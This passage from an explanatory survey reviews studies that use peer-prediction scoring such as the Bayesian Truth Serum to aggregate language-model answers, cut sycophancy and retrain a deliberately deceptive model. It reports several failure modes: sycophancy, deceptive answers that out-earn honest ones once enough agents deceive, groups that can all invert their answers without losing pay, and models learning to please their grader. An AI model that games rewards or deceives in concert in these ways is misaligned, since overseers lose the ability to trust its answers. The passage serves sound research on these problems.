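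This favours honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. People who disliked a film, for example, usually expect a larger share of others to dislike it than people who enjoyed it do. Each person therefore expects their own opinion to be more common than the group as a whole predicts. The argument requires many respondents who share the same prior and receive independent signals, and honesty is each person's best strategy only if the others are honest.

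In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu tried the method on 871 code-review items judged by four language models. Every version was about one percentage point less accurate than a simple majority vote, a statistically significant difference. Calibration error was 21% to 32% lower, so the method was better at measuring uncertainty than at choosing answers.

Liu gives two explanations for why the Bayesian Truth Serum did worse than majority vote. The first is that the models share training data. If several models learned the same mistake from the same text, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, but the method treats each answer as a separate signal. This explains why the method might not help, but it does not fully explain why it did worse than majority vote, which shared mistakes also mislead. The second explanation is that a model's stated confidence is a random draw, not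 a coherent belief. This may account for the rest, because only the Bayesian Truth Serum relies on the models' predictions about each other. Liu used the scores to combine answers, not to reward the models, so the test shows little about incentives.

### Peer prediction as a training reward

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, did use the score as a reward, in order to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to adopt the user's opinion. The small model SmolLM3-3B gave 64 answers with predictions to each true-or-false question, and each answer was treated as a separate respondent's. The training did not use the correct answers. Adding a user's opinion to the question changed 23% of the model's answers before training and 4% afterwards. Accuracy when the user stated an opinion rose from 80% to 93%.

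It is less clear that the incentive for honesty produced this improvement. Mytsyk and colleagues also trained the model with other rewards.

| Reward | Is honesty an equilibrium? | Change in answers that followed the opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Truth Serum | Yes, in very large groups | −19 points |
| Robust Bayesian Truth Serum | Yes, in groups of three or more | +11 points |
| Peer Truth Serum, which asks for no predictions | Only under an extra condition on beliefs | −15 points |
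| The prediction payment alone | It does not depend on the answer | −14 points |
| Correct answers | Not applicable | −18 points |

The reward with the strongest guarantee for small groups did not help, and a payment that ignored the answer worked almost as well as the full score. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest that the prompt alone, which told the model it would earn more for surprisingly common answers, may have discouraged agreement. Each result comes from one training run and 100 test questions, so small differences mean little. Under the same ordinary prompt, the full reward had almost no effect on three of four other models, and the evidence of an effect on the fourth was weak. The score also pays a group just as well if every member gives the opposite of its honest answer.

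Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use another form of peer prediction that works on long written answers. A small "expert" model estimates the probability of one model's answer, then estimates it again after reading a second model's answer. The second model's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new estimate to the old one. If its answer raises the estimate from 20% to 50%, its score is ln 2.5, or 0.92.

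Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers over low-scoring ones. The second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert model had only 0.135 billion parameters. Training on the direct judgments of a 7-billion-parameter model worked less well.

Here too, honesty is an equilibrium but not a dominant strategy. With four participants and a seven-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers earned more than honest ones once at least half the participants were deceptive. With a smaller expert, honest answers mostly still earned more. The scores rose with accuracy in mathematics (a correlation of 0.80 across topics) but fell with it in general knowledge (−0.56), so an organiser would need to test the method on questions with known answers before relying on it. Where an event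 will eventually settle the question, scoring reports against the outcome avoids making the reward for honesty depend on the other agents.

### Failures and repairs

The table includes some repairs from earlier sections, such as the discounted LMSR, the market for traders with limited budgets, and training with a proper score.

| Failure | Repair | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Bluffing or waiting to profit from a later trade | One sealed report, or smaller payments for later trades | One owner can coordinate several agents |
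| Too little money to reach one's belief | The Scaled Scoring Mechanism, or scores without stakes | Each scaled trade moves the price less |
| Misreading other agents' trades | Direct reports of evidence | Most of the payment rules rely on the others being honest |
| Random variation in answers | An average or median of several answers | Errors that all the answers share |
| Contradictory answers to linked questions | Asking the questions together | Consistent answers can still be wrong |
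| A wrong order based on a good forecast | Code that calculates the order | The stated probability may be false |
| Overconfidence or other bias | Calibration, or training with a proper score | The improvement may not carry over to new questions |
| No response to profit | Training with a proper score | The model may learn to please its grader |
| A stake in the price or the event | None of the one-shot designs | The organiser has to exclude or offset the stake |
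| No observable outcome | Peer prediction | Deceptive answers can win if enough agents give them |
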